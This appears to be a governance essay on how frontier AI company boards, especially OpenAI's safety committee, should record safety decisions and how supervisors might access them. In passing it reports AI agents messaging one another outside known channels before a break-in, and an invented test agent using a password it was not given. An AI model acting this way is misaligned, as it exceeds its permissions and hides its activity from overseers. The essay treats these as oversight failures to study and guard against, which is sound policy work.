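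*OpenAI Report Card* reports that California's attorney general is investigating the break-in, and that on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Either office could also ask for board papers, but it would be reading them months after the server crash.

### A new member for the committee

On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC, and would observe the company's board without a vote. He had led alignment research (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) at OpenAI until 2021. His appointment also met a late-October deadline for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests a public relations motive, since the appointment came amid an uproar over the break-in. The timing fits that explanation, but OpenAI had to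 appoint somebody by the deadline anyway, and it could have picked a much less outspoken candidate.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gives subjective estimates of the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI: 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A director who says this publicly before his first meeting is unlikely to be passive, but he may not be able to change decisions.

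Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. A federal official therefore now sees OpenAI's board papers, but he sees them as a director. In his government job, he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. This avoids a conflict of interest, but it also means the government learns nothing from his board seat. He wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but very little of the SSC's work is externally verifiable.

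### Three dismissals and a letter

In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the break-in investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. On 8 October the three published a letter they had sent to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council.

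In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they stayed within their jobs as they understood them. They fear that the dismissals have frightened their former colleagues, and that OpenAI may use the dismissals as a reason to restrict outside evaluators. They ask the company to keep its promise to embed such evaluators, to avoid building models whose reasoning people can't monitor, and to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups.

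OpenAI rejects the researchers' account. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives OpenAI's fullest account, which is that each researcher had broken the policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI also shared an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and said that the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns.

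Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. Employers often withhold such details, partly for legal reasons, so the silence doesn't show that the allegations are weak. The researchers give more specific accounts, but they are defending their reputations. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done. Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She admits opening a sensitive message, but says that it was an accident, that she had asked the IT department to remove her access, and that she reported it within minutes.

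The SSC doesn't appear to have replied in public. OpenAI made statements as a company but gave no indication of whether the committee had discussed the dismissals before or after they happened. A board wouldn't normally review individual firings, but two of these people had worked on the investigation the SSC was overseeing, so the committee had reason to ask whether their departure would affect that work.

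Board records could settle some of the disputed points. According to the letter, Balesni was talking to OpenAI's board members and senior executives about his work with other companies, and he understood that they supported it. Those directors could confirm or deny this in a short interview, and their emails might make the interview unnecessary. The letter also mentions rumours that a "board-level memo" had been shared, an allegation that the three say OpenAI never put to them. If the memo exists, a list of its recipients would at least show whether any of the three received it. The SSC's minutes should show whether the committee read the letter, what it asked managers, and whether the answers satisfied it.

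The records wouldn't show whether the dismissals were fair. Judging that would require the staff investigation itself, the IT department's log of Wang's request, and Korbak's messages to METR.

SB 53 offers the three limited help. It protects safety staff who take certain serious concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or people with responsibility inside the company, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators. Bonta's investigation of the break-in gives him a reason to ask for the SSC's papers from the summer, and from October if the dismissals affected that inquiry. It isn't public whether he has asked.

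## What should directors of AI companies have to record?

American company law gives directors a reason to write down how they oversee safety. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, expects directors to make a genuine effort to learn about the main dangers in their business. When shareholders allege that directors made no such effort, the minutes are often the best evidence for either side. But Delaware law requires much less than a supervisor would need, and since 2025 shareholders have found it harder to get other records when the minutes lack detail.

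### An ice cream maker and an aircraft maker

Lawyers call directors' duty to oversee their company the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case. Directors breach it if they never try to set up a system for reporting risks to the board, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore it. A shareholder has to show that the directors knew they weren't doing their job, not just that they were careless. Judges have called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. In one case, a bank paid $50 million in fines, but its directors were not held liable because they had put a serious compliance programme in place.

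Strine (2019) let one of these claims go ahead in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. It concerned Blue Bell, a large American ice cream maker whose products infected customers with listeria bacteria. Three people died in 2015, and the company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A shareholder used a legal right to inspect company records to obtain the board's minutes, and compared them with what managers had known.

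| Date | What managers knew | What the board's minutes contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2014 | A laboratory had twice reported signs of listeria at the Oklahoma plant within a week | Nothing about it |
| April 2014 | More tests at the plant were positive | Plant operations "discussed briefly", and a good report from an environmental regulator |
| September 2014 | Positive tests had continued, and there were ten over the year | A recent sanitation audit "went well" |
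| 19 February 2015 | Texas officials had found listeria in Blue Bell samples | Nothing about it |
| 25 February 2015 | The company had begun a limited recall two days earlier | The first discussion of the problem |

Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors replied that the company followed food regulations and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. Strine rejected this, because managers at any company are likely to mention operations at every board meeting. The ruling allowed the shareholder to gather more evidence but did not find the directors liable.

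*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) applied the same reasoning to Boeing after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. Software that relied on a single sensor had pushed both planes' noses down. The case was also at an early stage, so the judge had to accept the shareholders' detailed allegations as true. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. Its audit committee never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX between the plane's development and its grounding. Three people who attended the 2011 meeting where the board approved the plane said no director had asked whether its larger engines would affect safety.

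In 2018, a senior engineer at the 737 factory told managers that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". Complaints like his did not reach the directors, because Boeing's internal safety panel had no link to the board. A week after the first crash, the chief executive wrote to the directors that the fleet was safe, without mentioning the software. The board held its first call about the crash more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional.

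The directors' emails also counted against them. Shortly after the second crash, one director suggested devoting a whole board meeting to quality. Zurn treated this as evidence that the directors knew they should already have been overseeing safety.

Weil Gotshal's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) notes that the ruling also lets a court assume that evidence in the directors' favour doesn't exist if it isn't in the documents the company produced. It therefore advises boards to document their safety oversight in a form they can show to shareholders.

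A Delaware court would probably treat model safety at a frontier developer much as it treated food safety at Blue Bell, especially now that California and the EU regulate it. But the duty is easy to satisfy, because Strine asked whether the board had tried to set up a reporting system, not whether the system worked. OpenAI's SSC would very likely pass that test even if its members asked poor questions. The duty also protects the company and its shareholders, not the public. Boeing's shareholders could sue because the crashes cost the company more than $20 billion. If criminals misused a model and its developer lost no money, shareholders would have little to claim.

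### Shareholders' right to see the minutes

A shareholder in a Delaware company can ask to inspect its records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, and needs only some credible evidence. A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026) reports that Delaware's highest court now accepts sufficiently reliable hearsay. In that case, a shareholder in the media company Paramount had relied heavily on news articles that quoted unnamed sources. Investors in AI companies could easily collect such articles, because these companies' internal disputes often reach the press.

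In March 2025, Delaware narrowed what these shareholders can obtain. The new definition of company records covers minutes and board papers but not informal emails (Holmes, Crough and colleagues, *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*). Wright (2025), in *Moran v. Unation, Inc*, goes through the resulting rules step by step. These rules produce an odd result, shown here for a shareholder who has met the basic requirements.

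| What the board kept | What the shareholder can get |
| --- | --- |
| Minutes and board papers | The minutes and board papers |
| No minutes at all | Other documents that serve the same function, if they are essential to the shareholder's purpose |
| Minutes that skip part of the discussion | Emails and notes, but only with a "compelling need" and clear and convincing evidence that they are essential |

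According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets Senate Bill 21's Amended Books and Records*, a substitute for missing minutes has to let a reasonable reader learn substantially the same things as the minutes would have. So a board that keeps no minutes may have to hand over emails that a board with very brief minutes can keep private.

In *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc* (Mitchell, 2026), shareholders sought records about the private equity firm Thoma Bravo's agreement to buy Dayforce, a payroll software company, for about $12.3 billion. The document asking shareholders to approve the sale described what directors had discussed in executive sessions, but the minutes recorded little more than that the sessions took place. Mitchell, a magistrate, agreed that such gaps helped to justify an investigation. But the shareholders got only the financial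 forecasts that the directors had seen, not the directors' emails and notes, because they had not shown that the emails and notes existed or were essential.

Holmes and colleagues still advise companies to keep detailed minutes, because gaps in them encourage shareholders to demand emails. But a board that mainly wants to avoid scrutiny could read the Dayforce ruling as a reason to write very little.

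Directors have a much stronger right to inspect company records. Under the Delaware Code, any director can examine them for a purpose reasonably related to the role, and a company that refuses has to prove that the purpose is improper. A director who doubts a chief executive's account of a safety review can therefore ask to see the record of the decision, if someone wrote it down.

### A minimum record

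The following list is this reference's own synthesis, drawn from the Delaware cases, bank supervisors' practice and the disputes at OpenAI. No law or regulator requires all of it. The list would apply to the full board and to any committee that oversees safety.

1. Safety assurances, and the evidence directors saw. When a manager tells the board that a model has passed a review, the minutes should name the manager, the version of the model and the document the directors read. If they saw no document, the minutes should state that. An entry like this might have headed off the dispute over the GPT-4 approvals.
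2. Release decisions and their conditions. The entry should give the product, the decision-maker, the date and anything that must happen before or after the release. If the chief executive decides alone, the minutes should show when the directors found out. Otherwise a board's records could omit the company's most important decisions.
3. Exceptions to the safety framework. The board should record which rule the company set aside, who allowed it, why, and until when. Managers who skip a test can be tempted to argue that the rule never applied. If they have to make an entry, somebody must settle that question at the time.
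4. Incidents, with the date staff noticed the problem and the date the board heard of it. At Blue Bell the gap was more than a year.
5. Conflicts of interest. The minutes should describe the interest and show who left the room and who voted. For OpenAI's Cerebras contract, this would answer the obvious question.
6. Dissent. Directors who vote against a proposal should be able to add their reasons in their own words. This should apply to committees too, although the Basel Committee leaves dissent off its list for them, because at some AI companies a committee can stop a release.
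7. Executive sessions. The secretary needs the time, the people present, the subjects and any decisions, but not the debate. The Dayforce case shows how little survives without this.
8. Open actions. Each one should have an owner and a deadline, and should stay on the list until the directors agree to close it. Such a list would show whether OpenAI's directors followed up their complaint about ChatGPT's launch.
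9. Contacts from staff. The record should give the number and subject of the concerns that employees raised with directors, and what the board did about them, without naming the employees. Under SB 53, large developers already have to bring anonymous reports to their boards.
10. Messages about board business. Directors should use company accounts for these, and the secretary should keep them for at least three years, the period that Delaware's inspection right covers for many board records. Ilya Sutskever's disappearing memo would have broken this rule.

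If there is nothing to report, the secretary should write "none" instead of leaving the entry out. A false "none" is easier to expose than an omission because somebody had to write it.

### One release on one page

The company, the people and the model in this example are invented.

> **Safety committee, 4 March. Release of Heron 3.** Directors: Ms Brandt (chair), Mr Castell, Dr Dunne, Ms Oyelaran. **Assurance.** The chief executive said that Heron 3 had passed the release panel's review. Directors read the panel's decision of 2 March, which covers the chat product but not the coding agent. **Decision.** The committee voted two to one to release the chat product on 5 March, provided that the filter for cyberattack requests blocks at least 95 per cent of the test set that morning. It did not approve the coding agent. **Exception.** The safety framework requires 14 days of outside testing before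 release, but the testers will have had ten. The committee allowed this because their early results matched the company's own. The testers will complete the other four days by 8 March. **Incident.** On 19 February a test agent used a password that staff had not given it. Managers told the chair on 26 February and the committee today. **Conflict.** Dr Dunne owns shares in the firm that will host Heron 3, so she left the room for the release decision and did not vote. **Dissent.** Mr Castell voted against release. He wanted all 14 days of testing because the early results did not cover long tasks. **Executive session.** The directors met without managers from 15.30 to 16.10 to discuss whether the head of testing had felt pressed to finish early. The chair will ask her by 8 March. **Staff contact.** An employee wrote to the chair on 1 March about the shortened testing. The committee read the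 letter, and the chair will reply by 8 March. **Open actions.** The head of testing will report the filter result on 5 March and the outside testers' findings on 12 March. A January request to keep system logs for longer is three weeks overdue. **Messages.** Three directors discussed the shortened testing by text on 3 March. The secretary has saved the texts.

Each line could settle a dispute that might come up months later.

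| Line | Later dispute | What the line settles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assurance | A director says the chief executive hid the coding agent's missing approval | The director had read a decision that left the agent out |
| Decision | Managers put the coding agent on sale and say that the committee approved "Heron 3" | The committee approved only the chat product |
| Exception | A regulator asks whether the directors knew about the shorter testing | They knew, and they gave a reason |
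| Incident | Managers say they reported the password problem at once | They took a week to tell the chair and 13 days to tell the committee |
| Conflict | A shareholder alleges that Dr Dunne voted for her own profit | She did not vote |
| Dissent | The model causes harm during a long task, and directors say nobody saw the gap in testing | Mr Castell pointed it out before the release |
| Executive session | The head of testing says the directors never considered whether she was under pressure | They discussed it and agreed to ask her |
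| Staff contact | The company says the committee never heard the employee's concern | The committee read the letter on 4 March |
| Open actions | Nobody can find the filter result from release day | The head of testing had to report it on 5 March |
| Messages | Directors disagree about what they told one another on 3 March | The texts show it |

The record helps different people at different times. The line recording an exception protects directors from being accused of not knowing about it, but it also shows a regulator that the company departed from its own framework. The record can't show whether ten days of testing was enough.

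Without such lines, a court may have to guess what a board discussed. *Another "Minute About Minutes"* (Renck, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which directors gave conflicting testimony about whether their board had discussed a subject. The judge found that it probably had, because the subject was on the agenda and in the slides, and a board that met for two days was unlikely to have skipped a whole section. That reasoning was sensible, but the judge couldn't have used it to establish what the directors concluded.

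### Objections to fuller records

Many lawyers advise boards to keep minutes short because written records can be used against directors. In the Boeing case, a director's sensible email about quality became evidence against the whole board. Fuller minutes are most dangerous for directors who saw a warning and did nothing, and their lawyers have good reason to want the warning left out, because knowingly ignoring warnings is one way to breach the *Caremark* duty.

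Detailed minutes tend to protect careful boards. Delaware courts rarely penalise directors who looked into a risk and made an honest decision that turned out badly, and minutes are how directors prove they did so. Since 2025, a company can also insist that any document it gives a shareholder count as part of a later complaint, so the judge can read the whole document and not just the damaging sentence. But detailed minutes also tend to expose passive boards, so the boards that most need scrutiny would choose to write the least. This is an argument for making the record compulsory.

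Directors may also speak less freely if they expect to be quoted. Philip-Katyal (2026), in *Establishing Oversight of AI-Generated Board Minutes*, warns that automatic transcripts may discourage directors from challenging managers. The proposed record avoids this by covering decisions and evidence rather than speeches. It names directors only when they dissent or have a conflict of interest. The drawback is that a supervisor would still need interviews to learn who asked the hard questions.

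Some directors may avoid formally voting against a proposal if their names will be recorded. The rule about messages could also move sensitive conversations to phone calls and private meals, like the dinners before board meetings at Royal Bank of Scotland. No rule can prevent that, though a saved message at least shows that a conversation took place.

Any required form also invites boilerplate, and a secretary could fill in all ten headings without the directors having asked anything. This is harder when each entry needs a date, a version number or a named document that someone can check. The burden is also modest. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, and at that pace a company would write three or four full release records a year. However, a tidy record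 could make a supervisor too trusting, as orderly committees did at Royal Bank of Scotland.

Leaks are more dangerous for an AI company than for most others. A board paper might explain how testers got past a model's safeguards, or where the company stores the files that make up the model. These details belong in a restricted annex, which directors read on a secure system without keeping copies. The main record should still give the conclusion, for example that testers bypassed the filter in 12 of 200 attempts, and identify the annex by its date and version. Managers could hide bad news in the annex, so the directors should decide what goes there. Directors who can't keep a copy may also forget the details by the next meeting.

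Legal advice should go in a separate annex. The main record can show that lawyers gave advice, on what question and when, without revealing what they advised. Legislators could also extend the banks' privilege exception to AI companies. Even then, managers might send an awkward safety report through the legal department to make it privileged, so the facts and test results should stay in the main record.

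### Checking the record against the logs

A board's record is only as good as the information managers give the board, and companies usually test that information through internal audit. Internal auditors check a company's controls and report directly to the board, not to the managers they examine. Gomez and colleagues divide internal auditors' possible work at a frontier developer into three areas: the models, the systems around them, and governance, which includes board oversight and release decisions. Governance audits cost the least but can miss technical problems. In 2017, attackers broke into Equifax, an American credit reporting company, through a known software flaw it had left unrepaired, even though it had registers of its risks and rules for handling incidents.

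To avoid the same mistake, auditors would compare the Heron 3 record with the company's own systems. They would start with its entries and look for matching evidence:

- The release system should show that the chat product went live on 5 March and that the coding agent didn't.
- The test results should show what share of cyberattack requests the filter blocked that morning, on the version the company released.
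- The outside testers' account logs should show ten days of access before the release.
- The security team's records should show when staff first noticed the stolen password.

Auditors would also need to start from the logs and check them against the board's record, because a check that begins with the record can't find what it omits. They could list every model that the company released or began using internally, and every serious security alert, and then look for the matching entries. An auditor at OpenAI could have started with the server crash of July 2026.

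The more items an auditor checks, the less likely they are to miss omissions from the record. Suppose a company made 60 safety changes last year that belonged in the record and left out six. An auditor who checks ten of the 60 at random has about a 32 per cent chance of missing all six omissions. Checking 25 cuts this to about 3 per cent. Auditors should check every rare and important event, such as a release or an exception.

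Gomez and colleagues regard an annual audit as the normal minimum and consider it suitable for governance, where arrangements change slowly. They also describe quick reviews after unexpected events, such as a release without the required approval. These reviews give more limited assurance within six to eight weeks. Even a quick review would usually finish after the model had reached the public, so auditing the record is better at discouraging false entries than at stopping a dangerous release.

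The auditors need both skills and independence, which may be hard to combine. Company engineers understand the logs, but they shouldn't audit controls they recently designed. Outside firms look more independent but would have to see very sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who can bring in outside specialists and limit what each one sees.

Signatories to the EU's code of practice already have to make somebody responsible for checking their risk management and reporting the results to the board. They can choose how to do it.

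Logs have gaps too. An auditor who asked OpenAI for the logs of every known channel would have missed the messages its agents exchanged before the Hugging Face break-in. Auditors are also limited in what they can do with their findings, because they report to the directors. If they found that a safety committee had known about an unapproved release and left it out of its minutes, they would be reporting this to the board that committee belongs to.

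## Should supervisors be given access to AI company boards?

A public supervisor could act on an audit finding even if the company's directors would rather ignore it. Several writers want governments to supervise frontier developers but have written very little about boards.

### Proposals to supervise developers

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes that supervisors start with regular reports on a developer's activities, safety measures and test results. At first they would mainly pass good safety practice from one developer to another, though in extreme cases they could revoke a licence. Wills would let them observe internal meetings, but the paper doesn't mention boards of directors. That right would presumably cover board meetings, but a company could dispute this unless the law was explicit.

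Michael Bennett's LessWrong essay on dedicated continuous supervision builds on Wills's work. He wants each company to have its own team of supervisors, who would gather information all year. Bennett counts only three to six American companies at the frontier of AI, so teams of 15 to 20, like the Federal Reserve's at the biggest banks, would need 45 to 120 people in total. He notes that supervised firms usually pay for their supervision through fees. He describes supervisors in finance and nuclear power as meeting regularly with people at every level of a company, from the board down to business specialists.

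Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should regulate companies instead of particular models. For example, it could cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research last year or plans to do so this year. One reason they give, which applies directly to boards, is that a rule about models would not catch a developer that quietly abolished an internal body guarding against dangerous decisions. For instance, OpenAI could weaken its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) without any immediate change to its models.

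Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the regulation should be, from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. They mention boards once, when they raise but do not endorse the idea of requiring developers to appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to the directors.

### An industry regulator or a government one

Much of the American debate in 2026 concerned a different model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers must join and fund it, and the SEC supervises it.

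Thomas (2026) writes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that he proposed an AI version of FINRA in April, that Google adopted the structure in June, and that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body in July. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, then reported that the Trump administration was considering one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but the effort later stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

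Thomas's version of the industry's regulatory body would have staff who audit developers' practices, from choosing training data to monitoring released models. Each developer would also appoint safety officers who report directly to the regulatory body's board, the only board Thomas discusses. A safety officer could therefore warn that board about a risk without the developer's own directors knowing of it.

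Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts a narrow role for industry bodies but does not think they can replace public oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares AI companies paying for their own evaluators to banks before 2008 paying credit-rating agencies to rate the securities the banks were selling. FINRA limits industry influence by giving public members 12 board seats and industry 10.

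Giving an industry body access to board papers would be awkward. Thomas wants member companies to lend staff to the body's technical committees. These staff would be separate from the examiners, but directors would still worry that their plans might reach a competitor.

Congress has since moved towards a government regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, which would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require a licence before each release. SAFE is the closest to bank supervision because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Celeste Maloy, the Republican co-sponsor, says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes to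 check their work" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The main provisions of these bills cover models rather than directors, so an evaluator inside OpenAI could learn that a model had failed a test without learning whether the SSC had been told. If Congress passes SAFE, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which would leave Congress time to add a power to review board papers.

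### Four levels of access

A legislature that wanted supervisors to see how AI company boards work could choose from several levels of access. The staff numbers in the table are rough estimates for five companies and cover only the work on boards.

| Access | Legal power needed | Staff | Likely yield | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers on request after an incident | A duty to hand over board papers about any reportable incident | 2 or 3 | When directors learned of the incident, and what they did | The papers arrive after the harm |
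| Routine packs and minutes, with yearly director interviews | A standing right to records and interviews, with a penalty for refusal | 10 | False or missing information in what managers tell the board | Secretaries write minutes to please the supervisor |
| Occasional observation | A right to attend meetings that the supervisor chooses | 12 | How directors and managers treat each other | Directors may perform |
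| Permanent observer | A right to attend every board and committee meeting | 20 | Immediate knowledge of what happens in formal meetings | The supervisor shares the blame for the board's decisions |

Access after an incident would be the easiest to introduce. California already makes large developers report serious incidents, and an amendment could make them attach whatever the directors had received on the subject, with dates. Under such a rule, officials would have learned within days or weeks of the Hugging Face break-in whether the SSC knew about the agents' message board. But the rule would apply only after an incident. If a chief executive told the board that a safety panel had approved three features when it had approved one, and nobody suffered harm, the company would have nothing to report.

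Routine access would cover that case, provided examiners compared the papers with the company's own records. Suppose a company's board and its safety committee each meet eight times a year, with 220 pages of papers per meeting. At two minutes a page, an examiner would need about 117 hours to read them all. Interviewing 11 directors, at eight hours each including preparation and notes, would take another 88, for a total of about five weeks' work. Checking the papers against test results and release logs would take much longer, so the estimate is two full-time people per company.

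Timing matters more than staff numbers. A developer that releases a major model about every 110 days could release two before a supervisor finished a review on the Federal Reserve's timetable. The law could require companies to send board papers to the supervisor on the day the directors get them. An examiner who saw a release decision on next week's agenda could ask for the safety panel's decision before the meeting. This would give the supervisor much of the speed of a permanent observer without having an official attend board meetings.

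Occasional observation is a poor way to catch a particular decision. A supervisor who picks two of a board's eight meetings at random has a one in four chance of being present for any given one, and even then would hear only what managers claimed, not the evidence against it. Visits are better for learning whether directors interrupt, whether the chair cuts them off, and whether managers answer what they are asked. A few visits a year are enough for this, and supervisors could time some to coincide with release decisions.

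A permanent observer would hear every formal discussion, but important conversations often happen elsewhere. The four directors who dismissed Altman relied on a disappearing memo and private talks that almost certainly would not have included an official. An observer's presence could also push more of the board's debate into phone calls and dinners. At OpenAI, a supervisor could interview the Foundation's two observers, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, which would cost much less than sending its own observer to every meeting.

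Any of the last three levels would need a law that gave companies a reason to comply, such as Wills's proposed ban on training very large models without supervision. Lawmakers would also have to extend to AI companies the exception that lets banks share privileged legal advice with supervisors without waiving privilege. Otherwise, lawyers would tell directors to withhold much of the board pack.

### Capture and scarce expertise

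Supervisors can become too sympathetic to the companies they oversee, which economists call *regulatory capture*. Bennett describes two forms. Supervisors may go easy on a company because they hope to work there, or they may come to share its outlook after years of meetings with impressive people. Both are more dangerous in supervision than in ordinary rule enforcement, because supervisors use their own judgement and work mostly in secret. An official who spends years in the same boardroom is especially at risk of the second form.

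Bennett lists remedies from Wills's longer article. Agencies can assign supervisors to a different company at least every five years, make them wait several years before joining a company they supervised, and review one subject at several companies at once. They can also ask another agency to check the supervisors' work, or have one team member argue against the team's conclusions.

The waiting period would make it harder to recruit supervisors with the necessary expertise. A bank examiner who can't work for one bank still has many other employers to choose from. If the rule covered every company an engineer had supervised, an engineer who had supervised several could be excluded from most of the best-paid jobs in the field. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn that much. This is his main practical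 argument for an industry body, which could pay market rates.

Money isn't the obstacle. Even if all ten people who handled routine access earned $1 million a year, their pay would total $10 million, or $2 million for each of five companies. That is tiny compared with OpenAI's $20 billion contract with Cerebras. Not all ten would need to be AI engineers. A former bank examiner can see that a board pack left out a failed test, though an engineer would have to judge how much the test mattered. Two or three engineers could serve the whole group, and some might accept lower pay for a few years of unusual access and influence.

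Companies can also weaken a supervisor before it exists, by shaping the law that creates it. Anthropic circulated its own draft of a federal AI bill in 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* raises a similar concern about a federal working group that would design model reviews with the companies under review. Excluding companies would also be a mistake, because they know things that lawmakers need to learn. Lawmakers can reduce the danger by writing supervisors' right to board papers into the statute, so that supervisors do not have to negotiate for it company by company.

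### Performing for the observer, and sharing the blame

Directors may ask questions for show when a supervisor is present, and the films of British health boards suggest that an audience changes how directors behave. This would be a serious objection to board access if the supervisor relied on visits alone, but even a staged question usually gets an answer from a manager, which the supervisor can check against the company's records. If directors keep asking such questions after the observer leaves, even if they began doing so for show, the supervisor has improved the board.

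Shared blame is harder to deal with. If an official raises no objection when a board approves a model, and the model later helps criminals attack a hospital, the company will point out that the government was present. Tarullo observes that Congress has never specified how safe bank supervision should make banks, so people can blame supervisors at least partly for almost any bank failure. AI has no agreed measure of safety either, so its supervisors would be at least as exposed to blame. They might protect themselves by objecting to everything, or by keeping their distance, as Britain's Financial Services Authority did at HBOS when it worried about looking like a shadow director.

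A statute can deal with the legal side by providing that observers have no vote, that their silence is not approval, and that a company can't use their presence or silence as a defence in court. The SAFE draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would make it clearer who pays for the harm. Supervisors could limit themselves to written comments after the meeting, so that everyone could later see what they objected to and when.

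A statute cannot stop voters and journalists from blaming an official who attended a board meeting. Reading board papers carries less of this risk, because a supervisor that receives thousands of pages from five companies can reasonably say it did not examine every item. This is a good reason to prefer routine access to board papers over a permanent observer.

### Political misuse

Thomas notes that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so any agency that supervises AI companies would be under political control. The government has already used its powers over AI companies with little explanation. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Americans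 for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours regulation, complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria".

Access to board papers would add to this power. If Anthropic's directors had considered suing over the export controls, the board papers would probably have included their lawyers' view of the company's chances. A supervisor in the Commerce Department could then have read the legal advice of a company considering a lawsuit against the department. Other papers might cover lobbying, political donations, or plans to refuse a military contract. Officials could misuse such papers without issuing an order, because a company that knows the government reads its minutes may avoid discussing a lawsuit at all.

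Part of the reply is that officials already put pressure on AI companies without seeing any board papers. A supervisor that had to publish its criteria, give written reasons and defend them in court would have less freedom than the officials who disabled Fable 5. But other parts of the law would impose those limits, and Congress could grant access to minutes without them.

Supervisors' access should be limited to safety, security, releases and the directors' oversight of them, and should exclude disputes with the government, lobbying and donations. If a board paper covers both kinds of subject, the company could remove the excluded part, and a judge or an independent lawyer could check that it had removed nothing else. Some managers would hide a safety problem in a paper about a lawsuit, but an examiner would have a good chance of finding the same problem in the test records.

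An industry body offers another kind of protection. Under Thomas's proposal, only the body's board could remove board members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. But the agency supervising the body could still veto new board members and change the body's rules, so a determined administration would keep a good deal of influence.

### Stolen secrets and foreign developers

A regulator that tests every company's unreleased models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, as the Council on Foreign Relations article points out. Losing board papers would be less dangerous than losing the models, but a collection from five companies would still reveal which safeguards were weak, which releases were close and where each company stored its models.

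Bennett proposes that supervisors do the most sensitive technical work at the company's offices, so that they never take a copy away. The same rule would suit restricted annexes to board papers. Examiners could read the ordinary board papers on the company's system, and the agency would hold only their notes. It would still need to guard those notes carefully, because together they would describe the worst problems at every company.

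Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 adds a risk of insider trading, because its board papers now contain information that could move the share price, such as news of a delayed model or an unreported security breach. The supervisor would need to ban its staff from owning shares in AI companies and record who opened each paper.

An American supervisor can't make a foreign developer, such as a Chinese company, admit it to board meetings or hand over minutes. Thomas would instead stop cloud companies and resellers from offering foreign models in the United States unless the models had passed the same tests as American ones. For models that anyone can download, he suggests a register of versions that have passed tests. Neither measure would give supervisors any information about the people who decided to release the models.

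American companies could reasonably complain that they alone would have to show officials their board papers. But they already write the papers, so sharing them would take little extra work and would not slow a release unless the supervisor found something wrong. A company's poor oversight also endangers the public whatever its competitors do. The complaint would be stronger if supervisors used the papers to justify long delays that foreign companies did not face.

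Supervision would also miss some domestic developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that models well behind the frontier may one day be dangerous, and that their approach would then leave out many of the companies that matter. Supervisors couldn't read the board papers of hundreds of small developers, many of which would have no independent directors to interview.

### What cheaper substitutes would miss

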